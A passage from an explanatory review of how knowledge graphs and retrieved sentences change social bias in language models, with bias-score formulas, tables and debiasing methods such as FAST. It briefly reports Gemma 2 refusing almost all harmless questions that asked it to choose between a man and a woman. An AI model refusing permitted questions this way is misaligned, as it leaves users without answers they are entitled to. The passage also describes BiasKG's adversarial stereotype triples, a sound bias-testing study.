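Some systems give the language model the triples as vectors instead of text. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) trains a small network to convert the retrieved part of the graph into vectors, which an unmodified language model reads alongside the question. A classifier then picks the answer from the retrieved concepts.

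Other systems build a new graph for each user. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes how a program extracts names and relations from the user's own documents, groups them, and writes a summary of each group for the model to consult. Any bias in such a graph comes from those documents or from the extraction program.

### Whether these systems still use ConceptNet

None of these systems depends on a commonsense graph. Yu and colleagues tested STEM on Freebase, an older public database of facts about people, places and works, and Pirrò's main example uses Wikidata. Developers have a reason to prefer such graphs, since a large model is less likely to have learned the name of a stadium than what a knife is for.

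ConceptNet still appears in research, including *mCSQA* (2024) and Ralethe and Buys (2025). Tonga and colleagues adopted ATOMIC's format in 2026, but not its triples. There appears to be no published count of how many systems built on large models consult either graph. A reasonable guess is that few commercial products do, but that older research software and datasets still spread the graphs' contents.

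### Why a faithful system repeats a stereotype

Suppose a user asks whether a lawyer or a baker took missing money, but gives no evidence about either. A system that uses ConceptNet might retrieve (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and a harmless triple about bakers and bread. The prompt would then contain "lawyer is related to dishonest", "baker is related to bread" and an instruction to answer from these facts.

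The right answer is "nobody can tell", but only one of the two facts is about honesty, and the model has been instructed to use the facts it is given. If developers measure faithfulness by checking whether the retrieved facts support the answer, "the lawyer" may pass more easily than "nobody can tell".

In their ethics statement, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Freebase has significant demographic, cultural and geographical skews, and that STEM "inevitably reflects" the graph because they designed it to be faithful to the triples it retrieves. They advise users to treat STEM's answers as a report of what the graph contains. Their experiments measured accuracy, not bias, so they did not test this warning.

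### Adding stereotyped sentences to the prompt

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*. They collected 64,142 sentences from nine datasets about gender, age, race and religion. The sentences came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same claim about men, so the researchers could let a model retrieve only stereotypes, only their opposites, or a mixture.

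They tested 16 models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. Many of the questions deliberately lack the information needed to answer them. In one, a boy and a girl join a maths class, and the question is which of them performs poorly. One model correctly answered that there was not enough information, but it chose the girl when the ten retrieved sentences included "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math".

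For questions like this, the bias score is

$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{n_s - n_c}{n}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of stereotyped answers, $n_c$ is the number that go against the stereotype, and $n$ is the number of questions. If a model gives 20 stereotyped answers and 8 opposite ones to 100 questions, and says "unknown" to the rest, its score is 12.

The gender score rose in all 16 models when the prompt included stereotyped sentences, even though the prompt warned that the sentences might contain biases or stereotypes. In ten of the models, the 95 percent confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. The effect was generally much smaller when the question stated who had done what.

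The table separates each model's own bias from the bias the sentences added. "Tuned" versions were trained further to follow instructions, usually including training on human preferences about safe answers.

| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped sentences | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −1.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 5.7 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 18.9 | 27.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-7B, tuned | 10.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
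| Qwen-14B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-14B, tuned | −2.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.6 | 22.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-72B, tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

Tuning lowered the Qwen models' own bias, but it did not consistently reduce the effect of the retrieved sentences. The largest tuned model had almost no gender bias without retrieval, but retrieval added as much bias to it as to the untuned version. Testing the model alone would not have detected this added bias.

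Bias also depended on the proportion of stereotypes in the collection. The tuned Qwen-7B's score fell from 24.0 with only stereotypes to 15.4 with an even mixture and 10.2 with none. Its score without retrieval was 10.0, so even the balanced mixture made it more biased. For the tuned Qwen-14B, the mixture made little difference. Adding a triple about honest lawyers to balance (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) might therefore reduce bias in one model but not in another.

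Stereotypes about one kind of group could affect answers about another. The collection had no section on nationality. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about nationality, about two-thirds of the retrieved sentences were about race, and its score rose from 17.8 to 24.1. Cleaning only the triples about one category may leave related triples that have a similar effect.

### Do safety-trained models reject stereotypes?

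Some models resist biased triples, at least partly. *BiasKG* (Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on BBQ, giving them triples from a graph made entirely of stereotypes. This is the closest published work to a test of a biased commonsense graph. The smaller of two Llama 2 models gave biased answers 63 percent of the time without the triples and 43 percent with them when it did not have to explain its answers. Its share of invalid answers rose from 5 to 35 percent with the triples, and most invalid answers in the study seem to have been refusals.

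This is weak evidence of fairness, because the model was already giving biased answers to most of the questions. When it had to explain its answers, the triples made almost no difference. GPT-4 gave far fewer biased answers at first, but when it didn't have to explain them, the triples raised its rate from 1.6 to 8.9 percent. Luo and colleagues were trying to make the models fail, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary system would.

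Models can also stop refusing when a system retrieves harmless text. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted a description. For example, the choice for a philosopher whose work had impact was between Plato and Susanne Langer. The researchers retrieved biographies from a collection in which men outnumbered women. The score runs from −1 (the model always chooses the man) to 1 (it always chooses the woman).

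Without any biographies, Gemma 2 scored −0.032, which is close to neutral, because it refused 96.8 percent of the 220 questions. These figures imply that it chose the man in all of the about seven questions it answered. With one biography in the prompt, it refused only 14.5 percent and scored −0.673.

Llama 3.1 never refused, so its results are easier to interpret. Its score went from −0.073 without retrieval to −0.8 with one biography, which means it chose the man about 54 percent of the time without the biography and 90 percent with it. The prompt told the models to answer from the context, so most of this change may come from following that instruction rather than from a bias about men and women, though the result for users would be the same.

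Retrieval had the opposite effect on Llama's political answers. Without documents, Llama leaned strongly liberal, scoring −0.72 on a similar scale. With one document from a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, it scored −0.30.

### When ordinary text reduces bias

*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found that retrieval usually reduced bias when the documents were not selected for stereotypes. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B five passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia or from general web pages, then asked it to complete sentences with either a stereotyped or an opposite word. On a combination of StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a third test, its average bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. Bias also fell in two tests of longer answers.

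They suggest that varied text counteracts stereotypes. But the sentence-completion score allows another explanation. If $P(s)$ is the probability of the stereotyped word and $P(a)$ that of the opposite word, the score for one sentence is

$$\max\{0,\ \log P(s) - \log P(a)\}$$

This score counts a preference for the opposite word as zero instead of letting it offset a stereotype. Suppose the difference in logarithms is 3 for one sentence and −3 for another, so the average score is 1.5. If extra text makes the model less confident and halves both differences, the average falls to 0.75, although the model is as balanced as before. Repeating the test with passages on unrelated subjects would show whether the content of the extra text mattered.

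The reduction also did not extend to Mistral-7B, whose score on the same sentences rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with web pages. All the results come from single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

Step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference. When Llama had to explain its reasoning before answering, retrieving from Wikipedia raised its score from 2.77 to 3.41, whereas retrieval had lowered the score without that explanation. This is a concern for current systems because many of them reason at length before answering, but one experiment with an older model can't establish that they behave the same way.

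### How far the document experiments apply to graphs

The sentences that Zhang and colleagues used resemble triples written as text. For example, "Women don't know how to drive" could easily be a triple about what women are capable of. The biographies and Wikipedia passages resemble triples much less, because they give the model context that a triple lacks.

A commonsense graph would normally supply far fewer stereotypes than the stereotyped collection did. In the 2021 audit, only a small share of ConceptNet's statements about groups were positive or negative, so ten retrieved triples might include one stereotype or none. The collection also included sources used to write BBQ's questions, so the retrieved stereotypes probably fitted the questions unusually well.

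The wording of a graph fact could also affect a model's answer. A model might ignore "lawyer is related to dishonest" because it is vague, or rely on it because it comes from something called a knowledge graph. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same stereotype as a ConceptNet triple, as an ordinary sentence and within a longer passage, then comparing its answers.

A large model also draws on what it learned in training. In the STEM experiments, the retrieved triples contained only 52 to 82 percent of the correct chain of facts, depending on the questions. The model probably filled some of the gaps with what it had learned, and it could fill a gap with a stereotype in the same way.

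### Finding stereotype triples in a model's weights

A model can produce stereotype triples without access to a graph. In *Im not Racist but*, researchers had GPT-3 complete simple phrases about nationalities, religions and other groups, then used the results as examples for further rounds until they had 100 triples per group. They caution that a model can encode a stereotype without applying it, and some of their prompts deliberately invited offensive answers.

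#### Adding a small network to one layer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, looked for such triples inside the model. For example, they compared (Mom, is more likely to, take care of the child) with the same triple about Dad to find the layer that contributes most to the difference.

Suppose the model gives "take care of the child" a probability of 0.6 after "Mom is more likely to" and 0.2 after "Dad is more likely to". The researchers run the sentence about Dad again, but replace one layer's internal numbers with those from the sentence about Mom. If the probability rises to 0.5, that layer accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 difference. They repeat this for every layer and choose the one with the largest effect.

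They then attach a small network to that layer and train only the new network. Its training reduces the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|P(k_i) - P(k_i')\big| + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{1} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{2}$$

The first term is the average gap between the probabilities of each stereotype $k_i$ and its counterpart $k_i'$. The second term penalises changes to the model's overall predictions for the stereotyped prompts, and the third does the same for simple prompts about the same groups. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly these changes are penalised.

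The table compares the paper's de-biasing method, FAST, with two older ones and with ROME, a general method for editing facts in a model. Each method is applied to BERT. The first two measures in each category are the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The third is the percentage of commonsense facts about social groups, such as that mothers give birth, for which editing leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

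| Measure | BERT | CDA | INLP | ROME | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, StereoSet | 60.3 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 51.2 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 49.7 |
| Gender, facts retained | 100 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Race, StereoSet | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 62.3 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| Race, facts retained | 100 | 79.2 | 100 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

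FAST scored close to 50 on both stereotype tests and preserved most of the facts. It also worked on reworded gender stereotypes, where the preference for the stereotype fell from 59.2 to 50.8 percent. BERT's preference for meaningful sentences over nonsense hardly changed. The results for retained facts are less certain, because most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests the test may have contained only 48 facts.

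#### Switching off individual neurons

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) searched for smaller parts of the model. They extracted 1,018 stereotype triples from CrowS-Pairs, such as (young people, lack, work ethic). For each triple, GPT-4o mini wrote ten sentences with the group left blank, which BERT-based models then had to fill in.

For each neuron, the researchers estimated how much its activity contributed to the probability of the stereotyped group. They kept only neurons that contributed across many wordings of the same stereotype, because others might be reacting to a particular word. They suppressed a neuron by setting its activity to zero. FAST instead leaves the original neurons unchanged and adds new ones.

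Voria and colleagues report that the stereotypes were concentrated in small groups of neurons, and that suppressing these neurons substantially reduced stereotyped associations. Performance fell only slightly, if at all, on tasks such as detecting rude messages between software developers and classifying software requirements. Those tasks would probably not show whether the model had also lost harmless facts about the groups. A test like the one for FAST would be more informative, because a neuron that helps predict "young people" after a stereotype might also help predict it after an accurate statement.

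#### What editing the model leaves in the prompt

Editing a model does not change the graph, so a system could still retrieve a stereotype and put it in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical problem. They trained the tuned Qwen-7B to prefer less biased replies in 8,000 conversations, which lowered its gender score without retrieval from 10.0 to 6.3. It still scored 21.7 with stereotyped sentences in the prompt. Retrieval added about 15 points after the training, compared with 14 before it. In two other models, the training reduced retrieval's effect by only about two points each. Developers therefore need to test the edited model both with and without the retrieved material.

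### Using retrieved facts and graphs against bias

Retrieval can also supply sentences that contradict stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that these sentences lowered gender bias in 13 of the 16 models and raised it slightly in the other three, although the paper reports a fall in every model. In some models the bias changed direction. The tuned Qwen-14B's score went from −2.4 to −8.4, so it became more likely to choose the answer that contradicted the stereotype, although the right answer was still "unknown".

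Rewriting the retrieved text worked better than adding examples of unbiased answers to the prompt. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise the stereotyped sentences in neutral language before the model being tested read them. This lowered GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 6.4 and Qwen-7B's from 24.0 to 18.3. A graph-based system could similarly rewrite triples or leave out unsupported claims about groups, but the rewriting model might introduce its own bias.

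Zhao and colleagues instead control which documents the model sees and in what order. They estimate the bias of the answers as

$$R = b + \sum_{p} w_p E_p$$

Here $E_p$ is the average gender balance of the biographies in position $p$, from −1 if all are about men to 1 if all are about women. The weight $w_p$ measures how much that position affects the answers, and $b$ is the bias that remains when every position is balanced. Suppose $b$ is −0.1 and two positions have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If every biography is about a man, the predicted bias is −0.9. If the first position is balanced and two-thirds of the biographies in the second are about women, the predicted bias is zero.

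This formula predicted the bias of new combinations well in 17 of 24 settings, and the method reduced bias substantially in most settings. The method needs relevant documents about both groups, but for a question about lawyers, ConceptNet may have a triple about dishonesty and no suitable counterpart.

There is less evidence about training models on curated triples. FAST trained a small network on pairs of matching stereotypes, so its results show that curated triples can reduce bias in BERT when the training objective targets bias directly. They do not show that learning ordinary facts from a cleaned commonsense graph would make a model fairer.

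Graphs can also help researchers find bias. In *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, Adiba and Beheshti (2025) turn medical cases into small graphs of facts about each patient, such as symptoms, age, gender and location. They change one or more of these facts, generate new questions and compare the model's answers. They report that, across six language models and three datasets, this revealed more biased behaviour than the comparison methods did. Age and location affect which diseases are likely, so some differences between answers are medically justified, and someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which ones are unfair.
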